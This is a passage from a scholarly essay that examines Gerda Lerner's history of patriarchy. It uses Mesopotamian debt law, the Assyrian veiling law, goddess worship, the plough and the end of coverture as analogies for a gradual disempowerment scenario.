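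Specialists would also correct some of Lerner's categories. She lists 113 women and 59 children among the booty offered to a temple in the city of Umma. The Assyriologist Marten Stol (2016), in *Women robbed of their freedom*, discusses the same group and says it would be wrong to describe people given to temples as slaves. Temples also took in the sick and the daughters of the poor, and put all of them to work.

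Not every owner used slave women sexually. In about 2350 BC, the temple of the goddess Bau at Lagash kept a separate ration list for slave women of the queen's household, who spun wool, ground grain and worked in the kitchen and brewery. Lerner noticed that the list had about half as many children as mothers and that the ratio hardly changed over the years. Because sexual use should have produced more births, she concluded that these women had arrived with their children and served only as labourers. Some 500 years later, King Zimri-Lim of Mari, on the middle Euphrates, sent captive women to his textile workshops but had the most beautiful picked out for himself. The contrast counts against the claim in Lerner's concluding chapter that slave women were always exploited sexually as well as for their work.

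Slaves were also few in the records of the sun god's temple at Sippar, near Babylon. Of the 18,000 people named there, about 300 were slaves, and two-thirds of those were women. Captive women may have shaped how people thought about all women, as Lerner believed, but debt was a greater threat to most families than capture.

### Wives and children as security for debt

A man who borrowed silver or barley could offer members of his family as security. If he did not repay, the lender put them to work in his own house or sold them. Stol finds this custom throughout the three thousand years of cuneiform writing.

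One Sumerian official owed the state almost 49 kor of barley, and his possessions were listed in this order: a house, two beds, five chairs, two millstones, a wife, three daughters and a mortar. At Mari, the king demanded that an official in charge of dikes pay five minas of silver for his life (a mina was sixty shekels, or about half a kilogram). The man offered his house, then proposed to sell his wife and two slaves to raise two minas.

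Lenders also seized women to pressure borrowers, and often set them to grinding grain. Apprentice scribes practised writing letters about such seizures, including a plea for a man to come home before his wife and daughter die at the millstones. A woman held for ten shekels wrote to a man, apparently her brother, that "cold and drought eat my bones", and asked him for two shekels.

Hammurabi, king of Babylon, limited debt service in his laws of about 1750 BC. Under law 117, as translated in Milestone Documents' *Code of Hammurabi (Long Version)*, a wife, son or daughter whom a man sold or gave into service for a debt worked for three years and went free in the fourth. Lerner called this a "decisive improvement", because debt service had previously lasted for life. Under law 118, the limit did not apply to slaves. Under law 116, if a creditor's ill-treatment killed a pledged woman from a free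 family, his own son could be put to death.

That is roughly right, but kings had intervened long before Hammurabi. Around 2400 BC, Entemena of Lagash cancelled debts in barley and returned mothers and children to each other. The word for freedom in his proclamation literally meant "going back to mother". When the mother and sisters of an enslaved woman named Damqat tried to buy her back after twenty years, judges refused because no royal decree applied. Before Hammurabi's law, release depended on when a king issued a decree, what relatives could pay and what judges would allow. The law's fixed term would have made a large difference if creditors observed it.

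Outside Babylonia, wives were still sold or pledged for debt centuries after his reform. In thirteenth-century BC contracts from Emar, on the northern Euphrates, creditors sold a debtor's wife for seventy shekels, and she was to remain the buyer's slave "dead (or) alive". Anyone redeeming another Emar family had to hand over four "good" women in exchange. Assyrian husbands still pledged their wives in the first millennium BC. In Babylonia, however, wives had disappeared from debt pledges by the Neo-Babylonian period, around the sixth century BC, although parents still pledged children. House sellers began to note that their wives were present, which Stol interprets as a sign of the wives' consent. Babylonian husbands thus gave up one of their harshest powers at about the time Lerner says patriarchy was complete.

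Debt endangered men and children as well as women. Men pledged their sons, and a desperate borrower could sell himself. Mothers sold children during famines and sieges. Stol warns that his selection of extreme cases about women gives a biased picture of the system. *Studies in the redemption of persons* notes residual questions about the precise meaning of *kiššātum*, the usual word for debt servitude, and one specialist thinks it referred to families held because of a crime. Still, law 117 concerns a man who pledges his wife, and has no counterpart for a wife who pledges her husband.

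### Hammurabi's rules for wives

The laws on marriage combine protection with severe punishment, sometimes in adjoining clauses. Those on adultery, laws 127 to 132, depend on who makes the accusation and on what evidence:

- If someone catches a married woman lying with another man, the authorities tie them up and throw them both into the water. Her husband may choose to let her live, in which case the king spares the other man.
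- If her husband accuses her but nobody has caught her, she swears by the god that she is innocent and goes home.
- If other people accuse her without having caught her, she must undergo the river ordeal, in which the river god decides her guilt.
- A man who accuses another man's wife and cannot prove it receives a flogging and loses half his hair.
- A man who rapes a betrothed virgin still living in her father's house is put to death, and she goes free.

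A wife therefore had some defence against malicious gossip and a jealous husband. But adultery meant a man sleeping with another man's wife. A husband could have children by his slave woman, and laws 170 and 171 only settle what those children inherit. If he had called them his sons, they shared his property with the sons of his first-ranking wife; otherwise, they and their mother went free when he died.

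Divorce was cheaper and safer for husbands than for wives. A man who divorced a childless first-ranking wife returned her dowry and paid her the value of the bridewealth, the sum he or his family had given for her. If there had been no bridewealth, he paid sixty shekels, or twenty if he was a commoner. A wife who refused her husband could leave with her dowry if officials of her city quarter investigated and found her blameless and him at fault. If they found that she was wayward, squandered the household's goods and disparaged him, they threw her into the water. Few women with weak evidence are likely to have taken that risk.

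The rules on property were more generous. *RIME 4.03.06.add21 (Laws of Hammurapi) composite (P464358)*, an edition published by the Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative, records several of them. A man whose wife fell ill with a disease called *la'bum* could marry again, but he could not divorce her and had to support her for life, unless she preferred to take her dowry and leave. If he gave her a field or a house under a sealed document, her children could not contest it after his death, and she could leave it to the child she loved best. A widow kept her dowry and her marriage settlement and stayed in her husband's house. Before marrying, a woman could have a contract drawn up to stop creditors from seizing either spouse for the other's earlier debts. Both spouses were liable for debts they took on after the wedding.

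She could use most of this property but could not freely dispose of it. She could not leave her husband's gift to an outsider, and a widow could not sell her settlement, which went to her sons. The same limit applied to the *naditu*, a priestess who lived in a cloister. If her father had given her no dowry, law 180 entitled her to an heir's share of his estate for life, after which the share belonged to her brothers. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Women in Ancient Mesopotamia*, the naditu of Sippar did business in their own right between about 1880 and 1550 BC and were not expected to bear children.

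This helps to explain why Babylonian women could hold property and office while men controlled their sexuality, a combination that had puzzled Lerner. Families could safely let a woman manage wealth if they knew who would inherit it, and for a wife that meant knowing who had fathered her children. In Lerner's terms, a free wife was entitled to property and legal rights through her sexual and reproductive service to one upper-class man. The exception that best fits this explanation is the naditu, who had no children and so could run a business without producing rival heirs.

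### The bargain between king and household

Lerner explained the state's support for this arrangement as a bargain that nobody had negotiated. A man's authority at home made up for his dependence on the king, and the state got orderly households in return. The head of a family allotted resources to his dependants much as the state allotted them to him. Lerner thought men's control over their wives, daughters and minor sons was as important to the state as the king's control over his soldiers. Her main evidence was the number of laws regulating women's sexual behaviour.

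Hammurabi's laws on military service fit Lerner's argument well. Soldiers and certain fishermen held land from the king in exchange for service, and a man who sent a hired substitute on campaign faced death. If a soldier was captured, his son could take over the land by taking over the service. A landholder could not sell the land or sign any of it over to his wife or daughter, so the king's grants passed through men. Similarly, under the adultery law, what the king did with a wife's lover depended on whether her husband chose to spare her.

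The bargain is less neat than Lerner suggests. She believed that men dominated their wives before there were kings, so the state can at most have confirmed and enforced an authority they already had. Hammurabi also took power away from heads of households. He limited how long they could pledge their families, let neighbourhood officials examine a husband's conduct, and forbade a father to disinherit his son unless judges found a grave offence, and then only if the son repeated it. Hunter notes that in Lerner's own account public law was entering matters that had been private. A husband gained the support of the courts but also came under their supervision. The idea of a bargain explains why men who had little power outside the home might support such a state. It explains much less well how the state came about, because no known text has a king or a household head describing the exchange.

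### Laws, contracts and the specialists' silence

Hunter, who worked on ancient Greece, worried that Lerner relied on laws and neglected other sources for Mesopotamian life. In Greece law and life differed, and in Rome family practice was much less depressing than the legal texts, so Hunter suspected that the same was true of Mesopotamia. She found Lerner's account of continuous development "all too neat" for Mesopotamia too, where the data are spread over several millennia. She argued both points by analogy from Greece and Rome and left it to Assyriologists to test them.

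Assyriologists were slow to engage with Lerner's book. Vidal (2018) recounts in *Gerda Lerner y la Asiriología, un desprecio mutuo* that the Assyriologist Marc Van de Mieroop found in 1999 that no journal in the field had reviewed it, although the publisher had sent out copies. Van de Mieroop suggested that specialists thought the main thesis was polemical and lacked evidence, believed that Lerner misused cuneiform sources, distrusted any book that covered so many centuries, and perhaps resented its large sales. Vidal describes the thesis as a claim that patriarchy replaced a primitive matriarchy. Lerner did not claim this, so part of the rejection may have rested on a misreading.

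A more specific criticism came from Rivkah Harris, an Assyriologist who had read chapters of the book for Lerner and disagreed with them. In an article on the origins of prostitution, Lerner had argued that Mesopotamians honoured prostitutes attached to temples and despised the others. She cited as evidence an episode in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* in which the hero's companion Enkidu first curses and then blesses the prostitute Shamhat. Harris objected that Lerner had treated a literary episode as historical fact. Vidal replies that literature is good evidence for attitudes. He is right, but a poem cannot show how temples employed women, so Harris's objection stands on that point.

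Contracts and letters allow a better test of Hunter's first worry, and they confirm that some laws described things people did. Families of Assyrian merchants in the early second millennium BC wrote clauses into marriage agreements that protected a wife from her husband's creditors, much as Hammurabi's law 151 allowed. When a creditor detained one man's wife, the merchants' governing body in Anatolia ordered the husband to pay monthly for her food, oil and firewood and to give her a new garment every year. Wives could therefore be better protected in practice than the right to pledge them suggests, at least if their families had bargained well before the wedding.

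One woman was imprisoned for her father's debts and released when the king cancelled debts across the country. By then her husband had taken another wife and squandered her dowry. She sued to recover the dowry, and the marriage was dissolved. A reader of the law codes would not expect her both to suffer for two men's conduct and to have the standing to sue.

Women also had legal standing as guarantors for their male relatives, which could hurt them by making them responsible for someone else's conduct. Mothers, sisters and wives put their seals on agreements promising that a man would not run away or would turn up for work. At Nuzi, in northern Mesopotamia, sisters often acted as guarantors for their brothers, apparently on their own initiative. When a man sent to gather salt in the desert failed to deliver it, the authorities imprisoned his wife.

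Class probably mattered as much as the wording of the laws. *Women's work in the first civilisations* argues that patriarchal control was very important where there was wealth to inherit and much less so among the poor. The debt records partly support this, because poor households lost sons as well as daughters. But they also show that poverty exposed wives to a power that richer husbands seldom needed to use. Stol's *Women in Mesopotamia*, which covers 3000 to 300 BC, considers the position of wives and widows well documented and notes that it varied by region and period. Hunter's second worry is therefore justified. The position of wives on pledging, the best-documented point, improved under Hammurabi, was very bad at Emar and in parts of Assyria, and improved again in Babylonia.

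### Small changes and sudden ones

Much of the written evidence records small transactions, such as a father agreeing to a marriage, a borrower pledging his daughter until the harvest, or a scribe adding a clause to a contract. Nobody involved needed a view about the position of women in general.

But sudden changes were also common. A free woman could become a captive labourer on the day her city fell. A royal decree could release debtors' wives across a kingdom at once. A conquest may also have ended an office held by women. For about two centuries or more, kings appointed a daughter or sister as high priestess of the moon god at Ur. The custom ended after the death of Enanedu, a sister of King Rim-Sin of Larsa, whose kingdom Hammurabi conquered in about 1763 BC. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the change of dynasty was responsible. Some twelve centuries later, the Babylonian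 king Nabonidus tried to revive the office for his own daughter.

The changes were both gradual and sudden, and the sudden ones did not all go in one direction. None of them started the process. Men were pledging their wives long before Hammurabi's laws, and captors were enslaving women before the third dynasty of Ur. If any one of these kings had lost his war, another would probably have taken captives and needed soldiers. Lerner was right that the written record contains no single defeat of women, but it does show armed men seizing particular women over hundreds of years, and captive slavery could hardly have existed without these seizures.

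That limits Mesopotamia's value as a precedent for gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to seize anything by force. Debt is a closer parallel than conquest. Each lender wanted only to recover his silver, but together lenders helped produce a society in which a wife could be listed alongside millstones and a mortar. However, they were using an authority that husbands already had, so even the debt records show how people exploited women's subordination, not how it began.

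## The Assyrian veiling law and the decline of the goddesses

Lawmakers in Assyria, in northern Mesopotamia, regulated how women dressed in the street as well as debt and marriage, and they ordered bystanders to help enforce the dress rules. Lerner built a chapter around the veiling law because she thought it was the most dramatic case of a state dividing women by their sexual conduct.

### Who could wear a veil

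The law is section 40 of a tablet from Ashur, the religious and political capital of Assyria. *The Middle Assyrian law-book about women* describes the tablet as a slab of fired clay 32 centimetres high, with four columns of text on each side, and dates it to 1100 BC. The scribes were probably copying a text some 300 years older, according to Fales (2021), in *Veiling in Ancient Near Eastern Legal Contexts*. Excavators found 14 such tablets, now called the Middle Assyrian Laws, but nobody knows whether they ever formed a single code. This one, tablet A, has 59 provisions on women, and section 40 sets these rules for the main street:

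| Woman | Rule | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Wife, widow or other Assyrian woman | Head covered | None stated |
| Concubine out with her mistress | Veil | None stated |
| Married *qadiltu* | Veil | None stated |
| Unmarried *qadiltu* | Bare head | None stated |
| *Harimtu* | Bare head | Loss of her clothes, fifty blows with rods, hot pitch over her head |
| Slave woman | Bare head | Loss of her clothes, both ears cut off |

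*Qadiltu* means a holy or pure woman, though scholars disagree about what she did. Most of them translate *harimtu* as "prostitute".

Anyone who saw a harimtu in a veil had to seize her, find witnesses and bring her to the palace entrance. The captor kept her clothes but could not take her jewellery. A man who saw her and let her go received fifty blows himself. Officials then pierced his ears, threaded them on a cord and tied it at his back, and he worked for the king for a month. Whoever had informed on him got his clothes. A man who let a veiled slave go received the same punishment once his accusers had proved the charge. Bystanders could gain by reporting an offence and be punished for ignoring one, so Assyria needed no special police to enforce this law.

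Under the next section, a man could make his concubine a wife by assembling five or six of his comrades, veiling her in front of them and declaring, "She is my wife." The text does not mention her saying anything. A veil could create a woman's legal standing as well as display it, which may be why officials treated unauthorised veiling so seriously. They left some other offences to husbands. In Oracc's *KAV 001 (MAL A)*, an online edition of the same tablet, a man whose wife gave away goods from his house had to prove the charge and then punished her himself, unless he was sick or dead.

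### Respectable and not respectable

Lerner argued that the veiling rules divided women by their sexual ties to men, not simply by wealth or freedom. Women who served one man and lived under his protection counted as respectable, and the rest were public women. A harimtu might be free, yet she went bareheaded like a slave, while a slave who was her master's concubine could wear a veil beside his wife. Lerner called the pitch the only veil the law allowed a prostitute. To remove it, the woman would have to shave her head, which would disfigure her and deprive her of her living.

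Lerner thought the purpose of the law was obvious, though G. R. Driver and John Miles, whose commentary she used, found it obscure. In her account, slavery and debt had produced a class of prostitutes, while propertied families had come to treat a daughter's virginity as an asset. The state therefore took on the task of distinguishing respectable women from prostitutes, and it punished men who sympathised with women who broke the law. She saw the same public interest in section 53 of the tablet, under which a woman who ended her own pregnancy was to be impaled and left unburied. Fathers had long decided whether a newborn lived, and in her view a woman who took that decision herself now committed something close to treason.

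Lerner's rule explains most of the veiling list, but some entries do not fit. Widows covered their heads although they no longer served any man. Fales takes "Assyrian women" to mean free women from established native families, so birth mattered too. The ban on slaves' veils applied whether a slave slept with many men or none. The lawmakers seem to have separated free women from slaves first and then sorted the free women mainly by their connection to a household.

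The Assyriologist Jerrold Cooper, whom Fales quotes, suggested that the law had a more practical purpose, "visually marking the sexually approachable and the unapproachable". A man could then tell which women he might approach without wronging another man. Cooper's reading is compatible with Lerner's, because a rule meant to protect husbands would still give wives a reason to keep their distance from other women.

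Both readings assume that a harimtu was a prostitute. In 1998 the Assyriologist Julia Assante argued that she was not, and that scholars had mistaken single women for prostitutes. Fales thinks that Cooper has since settled the question in favour of the older translation, though he notes an indirect reply by Assante in 2007 and a book by Stephanie Budin in 2021. If Assante is right, Lerner's history of prostitution loses much of its evidence, but her interpretation of the veiling law becomes stronger, because officials would have been flogging unmarried women, rather than prostitutes, for dressing like wives.

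The qadiltu is a bigger problem for Lerner. She translated the title as "sacred prostitute" and inferred from the unmarried qadiltu's bare head that sexual service to the temple was no longer honoured. But an Assyrian palace decree mentions the qadiltu alongside the midwife, so she may have purified women after childbirth. Lerner herself reported that wealthy Babylonians hired women with the equivalent title as wet nurses. Some scholars still compare the qadiltu to a prostitute. Until scholars know what the qadiltu did, they cannot use the law to show that her status had fallen.

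Lerner treated section 40 as representative of the region, although she admitted that Assyria was more militarised than its neighbours and that its laws were harsher. She did so partly because many Assyriologists assumed that the region shared a common body of legal ideas, and partly because veiling later became so widespread. She overstated how typical the law was. Stol says that veiling was not known in Babylonia, and Fales writes that the rules stand "in splendid isolation", with no comparable evidence from the remaining seven centuries of Assyrian history.

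Everyday Assyrian documents also give a milder picture than the laws. Women made contracts on behalf of absent husbands, lent and borrowed, adopted children and bought property. Fales suggests that the laws may reflect the stricter moral climate of Ashur, with its temple and palace. Lerner, however, cited Claudio Saporetti, who had found private contracts showing the low status of poorer women. Both could be right if prosperous wives escaped much of what the laws allowed and poor women did not. The veil did matter outside the law, at least as an ideal. An Assyrian prayer for a woman in a dangerous labour says that she no longer wears a veil and no longer feels shame. Section 40 is much better evidence of what officials in one capital wanted than of how women lived across the Near East.

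### Why women cooperated

Lerner argued that wives who could wear the veil had status to lose, which helped explain why women took part in a system that subordinated them and taught it to their daughters. Paternalistic dominance was an unequal exchange of obedience for support. A son obeyed his father until he headed his own household, whereas a daughter usually passed from her father's authority to her husband's. Her duties often continued, in law and in practice, after her father or husband had stopped providing for her.

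Class made it harder for women to see what they had in common. A rich man's wife shared his power over poorer men and women, and Lerner thought people with some power struggle to see themselves as deprived. Women were also unusual among subordinate groups in belonging to every class. Enslaved parents could tell their own family's interests from their master's, and protecting the family was a major cause of slave resistance. A free woman's family, however, included the men who had authority over her. If she rebelled, her relatives might cast her out, and Lerner gives examples of women who helped punish a girl for damaging the family's honour. People who voluntarily let an AI system decide for them do not usually face such a threat.

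Schooling mattered because it gave people the means to question all this. Lerner argued that women lacked education, uninterrupted time, contact with other thinkers and a history of their own. Most knew of no women who had ever lived without male protection, and she believed that people cannot imagine an alternative without a precedent. Her claim that women knew of no precedent is too strong for Mesopotamia. Residents of Sippar could see cloistered women running businesses, and under the Assyrian laws a widow with no sons and no father-in-law could go where she pleased.

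Deniz Kandiyoti, a Turkish scholar of gender and development, gave a more exact account of women's cooperation in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). She argued that women plan within the rules of their own society, and that different rules produce different kinds of resistance. In what she called classic patriarchy, which she placed in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East and much of South and East Asia, a bride joins her father-in-law's household, where she ranks below the men and her mother-in-law. Sons give her security, and she can later command their wives. An older woman therefore has good reason to defend the arrangement that made her miserable when she was young. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, wives who farmed independently could expect less support from their husbands, and they resisted more openly when men demanded extra unpaid work.

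The Assyrian laws fit classic patriarchy in one respect. Under section 46, a widow whose husband had left her nothing could live with her sons, who had to feed her. Lerner also observed that mothers of sons had more security than other women. Kandiyoti added that women under classic patriarchy endure hardship when young and gain rewards when older, which explains why they might oppose a reform that would help their daughters. If young men start earning wages and leave home with their wives, an older woman loses the reward for decades of obedience.

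Lerner gave two explanations for women's cooperation, and they are in tension. She called it rational for a dependent woman to seek a strong protector, but she also said that women cooperated because they had absorbed the idea that they were inferior. If the need for protection was the main reason, cooperation should weaken soon after women gain incomes and legal rights, whereas if belief in their inferiority was the main reason, it should persist for generations. Laws and contracts can't show which reason mattered more in the ancient world, because they record what women agreed to and hardly ever what they thought.

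### The goddesses' long survival

Women lost power in daily life without losing respect to the same degree in religion. Lerner's best example is the sacred marriage, a rite that probably began in the Sumerian city of Uruk before 3000 BC. In the rite, the goddess Inanna took the god Dumuzi as her lover. The king or a high priest played Dumuzi, and a priestess may have played Inanna. In the poems, Inanna approaches Dumuzi first, and the crops grow after their union. Temples to various fertility goddesses celebrated such marriages for nearly two thousand years, while nearby families sold daughters to pay their debts.

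In Lerner's account, as kings grew stronger, the mother goddess became the wife of the chief male god, and separate goddesses took over sex and childbirth. Assyria fits this account, because by the time of the veiling law its kings traced their right to rule to the god Ashur, who also commanded them to enlarge his land.

Hebrew monotheism went further by removing the god's wife. The God of Genesis creates the world by speaking, without a goddess. Lerner compared the story of Eve with a Sumerian myth in which the goddess Ninhursag grows eight plants and forbids the gods to eat them. The god Enki eats them, and she condemns him to death, but then relents and creates a healing deity for each of his eight diseased organs. The deity for his rib is Ninti, whose name can mean both "lady of the rib" and "lady of life". In Genesis a male god makes the first woman from a man's rib, and the man names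 her, as he has already named the animals. Babylonians had praised the goddess Ishtar for making women fertile, but in Genesis God opens the wombs of Leah and Rachel. The sign of his covenant with Abraham is circumcision, so women belong to the covenant community mainly as mothers of sons.

Lerner placed the beginnings of women's subordination thousands of years before Hammurabi's laws, and Aristotle's secular theory of women as incomplete human beings came about 1,400 years after them. For much of this delay, a Babylonian woman could pray to a powerful goddess and see a king's daughter in charge of a temple, although her husband could pledge her as security for a loan. The honour given to goddesses and priestesses was therefore a poor guide to how much power ordinary women had. The gradual disempowerment scenario includes a similar delay, with elections continuing after voters have lost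 most of their influence.

But "delay" may be the wrong word, because it suggests that religion eventually changes to match social life, and often it doesn't. Athenians still honoured Athena in Aristotle's day, while the law kept Athenian wives dependent on men. If goddess worship and male dominance can coexist indefinitely, the fall of a goddess needs some other explanation, such as a change of dynasty or a rivalry between priesthoods.

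The same point counts against the popular story that women's status fell along with that of the goddesses. Eller argued against prehistoric matriarchies partly from studies of other societies and partly from prehistoric art. Lerner conceded much of the argument about art. Archaeologists have found female figurines with exaggerated breasts and hips across Europe and the Mediterranean, and she wrote that nobody would ever know how people used or worshipped them. Her account also didn't depend on a matriarchy, because it held that women were already subordinate while the goddesses were still powerful.

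Tikva Frymer-Kensky, a scholar of Mesopotamia and the Bible, argued in *In the Wake of the Goddesses* (1992) that Mesopotamian goddesses had lost most of their importance well before Hebrew monotheism. She also found that the Hebrew Bible treats women as socially subordinate but not as a different kind of being. Lerner could accept the first point, since she too dated the decline from the growth of kingship. The second is more damaging to her account of what the decline did to women, because it would move much of the responsibility from Genesis to the Greeks and later interpreters.

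Lerner's own examples show how much depended on interpretation. In 1617 Rachel Speght, the seventeen-year-old daughter of an English clergyman, argued that God had taken Eve from Adam's side, near his heart, to make her his equal. Sarah Grimké, an American, made a similar case from the word "companion" more than two centuries later. Lerner noted that such women were arguing against an established tradition backed by theological authority, but they still found support for equality in the text that was supposed to have made their subordination invisible. It is therefore doubtful that losing the goddesses made women's position much harder to question. Aristotle's claim that women were defective by nature gave them less basis for arguing that they were equal.

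### Accident and intention

Lerner did not think that anyone had planned patriarchy, but she thought some steps toward it were deliberate. In her concluding chapter, she distinguished two ways in which men came to control a society's symbols. She wrote that women's exclusion from education "happened inadvertently", mainly because military elites had come to power and class divisions had hardened. But she called male control over definitions "deliberate and pervasive". This was the power to decide what a human being is, which events count as history and what God is like.

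Lerner offers some evidence of the exclusion. An early Mesopotamian list of occupations includes a female doctor and a female scribe. In a list from the seventh century BC, none of the doctors or the 25 scribes are women. The change is suggestive, though such lists were a kind of dictionary and not a count of real people. It also does not show whether anyone intended the exclusion.

Lerner's evidence for deliberate control is uneven. Aristotle certainly meant to argue that women were inferior. Genesis may have been written mainly to defeat rival cults, in which case women's exclusion from the covenant would be a by-product of that conflict. Men's definitions were pervasive, but that doesn't show what men wanted from them. The veiling law is the clearest case of intention, because someone had to decide which women could cover their heads and how many blows to give any others who did.

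The Assyrian lawmakers behind section 40 need not have wanted anything as large as patriarchy. They may have wanted orderly streets or fewer quarrels between husbands. Veils were also already linked to marriage. Some four centuries earlier, envoys from Mari, on the Euphrates, had veiled a princess of Aleppo when she married their king. Assyrian officials added enforcement by informers and punishment with rods and pitch to this existing custom. Lerner's history can therefore support the claim that a system of domination may develop without an overall plan, but it gives no example of one that developed without people deliberately enforcing it.

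## The plough and married women's property

The gradual disempowerment scenario assumes that institutions treat people well partly because they need their work. If so, a group whose work loses value should also lose standing. Lerner looked mainly at the control of women's sexuality and did not test this, but economists have since studied two changes that help test it. The first is the adoption of the plough, which may have taken women out of field work and lowered their standing for thousands of years. The second is the expansion of wives' legal rights in Britain and the United States, which began in the nineteenth century. Here the prediction is that wives' work had become more valuable first.

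### Boserup's hypothesis

The Danish economist Ester Boserup set out the plough hypothesis in *Woman's Role in Economic Development* (1970). She compared plough farming with shifting cultivation, in which farmers work temporary plots with hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, a firm grip and bursts of power, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it. Ploughed land also needs less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. Ploughing is harder to combine with childcare than hoeing, because it is harder to interrupt and oxen are dangerous to small children.

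Preparing the soil takes about a third of the time spent on farming, so these differences mattered. Men came to do most of the field work, and women worked at home. In time, people concluded that women belonged at home, and they could go on believing this after they stopped farming.

Boserup also connected the plough with the veil. She wrote that some village women in plough regions did no farm work, lived in seclusion and went out only when veiled. Assyria fits this description, but Babylonian farmers also ploughed, and Stol found no veiling in Babylonia. The French historian Fernand Braudel went further and claimed that the plough reached Mesopotamia around the fourth millennium BC, took women out of the fields, turned matriarchy into patriarchy and replaced mother goddesses with male gods. But the goddesses kept their temples for another two thousand years. In Lerner's chronology, the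 plough also came too late to have started male dominance, though it could have strengthened it.

### From the fields to immigrants' daughters

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, first tested whether women did less field work where people ploughed. Their data came from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation, about 160 of which used the plough. On a five-point scale from farm work done only by men to farm work done only by women, plough users scored 0.88 points lower than comparable groups. In a smaller sample of well-documented societies, women in plough societies did a smaller share of every farm task, from clearing land to harvesting. They did not clearly do a larger share of any other recorded work, such as milking, crafts or trade.

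The researchers then matched 7,612 living languages to the groups in the Atlas and used a population map to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. They compared countries, controlling for present income and for the ancestors' soil, climate, large animals, settlements and political organisation. Where everyone had plough-using ancestors, women's labour force participation in 2000 was 12 percentage points lower than where nobody did. The share of firms with a woman among the owners was 15 points lower, and women's share of parliamentary seats was 5 points lower. Plough ancestry explained only 6 per cent of the variation in women's employment between countries.

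Alesina and colleagues also addressed Engels's theory that private property caused women's subordination. They controlled for the ancestors' rules on inheriting land and on where couples lived after marriage, and the estimate for employment hardly changed. This suggests that the plough was not just a stand-in for private property, though it does not refute Engels.

Comparisons within a country are more convincing, because countries differ in many ways. Census records from eight countries give the ethnic groups of 4.5 million women. Among women living in the same district, those from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. There was no clear effect in Mongolia, where people lived mainly by herding, or in the Philippines. The World Values Survey did not record ethnicity in enough detail, so the researchers had to infer people's ancestry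 from where they lived. This survey showed no effect on women's employment within countries, but people in plough districts were still more likely to think that men make better political leaders.

Part of the difference could come from laws and labour markets instead of beliefs. Comparing the daughters of immigrants to the United States helps separate the two, because these women live under the same laws and are in the same labour market whatever their ancestors farmed with. Women whose parents both came from a country of plough users were about 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose parents came from a country without plough ancestry. Among married women the gap was nearly 14 points. A wife was also less likely to have a job if her husband had plough ancestry. In Europe, immigrants' children with plough ancestry were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree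 that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues estimated from these comparisons that inherited beliefs account for between a third and a half of the plough's effect. The European estimates are fragile, though, because they fall by about half without a control for income in the parents' country.

### Doubts about the plough

Societies that already kept women at home may have taken up the plough more readily. To rule this out, Alesina and colleagues used an instrument, a factor that influenced whether people adopted the plough but could have affected women's position today only through the plough. Their instrument was the kinds of cereal that the ancestors' land could grow. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare large areas quickly. With this method, the estimated effect on women's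 employment rose from 12 points to about 22.

That estimate is weaker than it looks. Land suited to sorghum and millet made little difference to whether people ploughed, yet women's labour force participation is much higher today in countries whose people's ancestors lived on such land. Something other than the plough must therefore connect that land with women's employment, but a valid instrument can affect the outcome only through the plough. A formal statistical test also points to this problem for employment, though not for firm ownership or seats in parliament.

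Later research raises further doubts. Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard reported in 2015 that women have less equal roles in countries whose people have farmed for longer, even after accounting for plough use. One of their explanations is that early farming led to more births, which is close to Lerner's view that farming made women's fertility worth controlling. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly criticised research that traces present differences to the distant past. Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, so almost any historical pattern can appear to predict a modern one. The plough study's country comparisons are open to this criticism. Its census comparisons are less so, because they compare women in the same district.

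Boserup's hypothesis and the test of it both concern work and public life outside the home, which is only part of what "standing" might mean. Alesina and colleagues state that the hypothesis does not address whether women were better or worse off. Hoe farming did not guarantee women much power, since most gardening societies trace descent through the father.

Still, the plough probably moved women out of an important kind of work without anyone planning it, and beliefs formed in those conditions probably lasted after most people had stopped farming. Those beliefs could also weaken fast. Labour force participation among American women aged 35 to 44 rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970.

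### The end of coverture

Under English common law, which most American states inherited, an unmarried woman had nearly the same economic rights as a man. She could own land, make contracts and write a will. When she married, she came under coverture, the rule that merged her legal identity with her husband's. Her money, belongings and earnings became his. She kept formal ownership of her land, but he managed it and took the profits. She could not make contracts without his consent, and if they separated he kept the children. Rich families could avoid some of this by putting a daughter's property in trust.

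Lawmakers dismantled coverture piece by piece, and nearly all of them did so before women could vote for them.

| Right | England or Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of children | 1839, for children under seven; later for all minors | Iowa in 1838, then other states |
| Divorce | 1857, through secular courts | For cruelty, in almost every state by 1900 |
| Property and earnings | 1870, extended in 1874 and 1882 | From 1839; control of both in 44 of 48 states by 1920 |
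| Vote for school boards | 1870 | Kentucky in 1838, then other states |
| National vote | 1918 for most women over thirty; 1928 on the same terms as men | 1920 |

Historians disagree about which American married women's property law was the first. Mississippi passed one in 1839, after a financial panic, but such laws mainly protected a wife's property, including enslaved people, from her husband's creditors. Maine passed a broader law in 1844. By one count, Massachusetts was the first state to give wives control of both their property and their earnings, in 1846, and Louisiana was the last, in 1980. Women also gained the vote unevenly, since southern states kept most Black women from voting until the 1960s.

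While women gained some rights, they also faced new restrictions. From the late nineteenth century, almost every American state passed special limits on women's working hours and conditions, which lasted until the 1960s. Until the Second World War, many employers refused to keep married women as teachers or clerks. Lerner found that patriarchy was built piecemeal, and this part of it was also dismantled piecemeal.

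### What men stood to gain

The timing of the property laws does not support the explanation that wives gained rights because their labour had become more valuable. By the end of the nineteenth century, only about 13 per cent of married women in England and fewer than 5 per cent in the United States were in the labour force. *Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt, 2009) also cites a study which found that more women worked in the states that had not yet passed the laws.

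In Doepke and Tertilt's own explanation, a man weighs his wife's rights against those of other men's wives. He would like his own wife to have no rights, but he wants his daughters to be able to stand up to their husbands. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people. They assume that mothers care more than fathers about children's welfare, so children get more schooling when their mothers have a say. Because a law has to treat all wives alike, he can get these benefits only by giving up power over his own wife.

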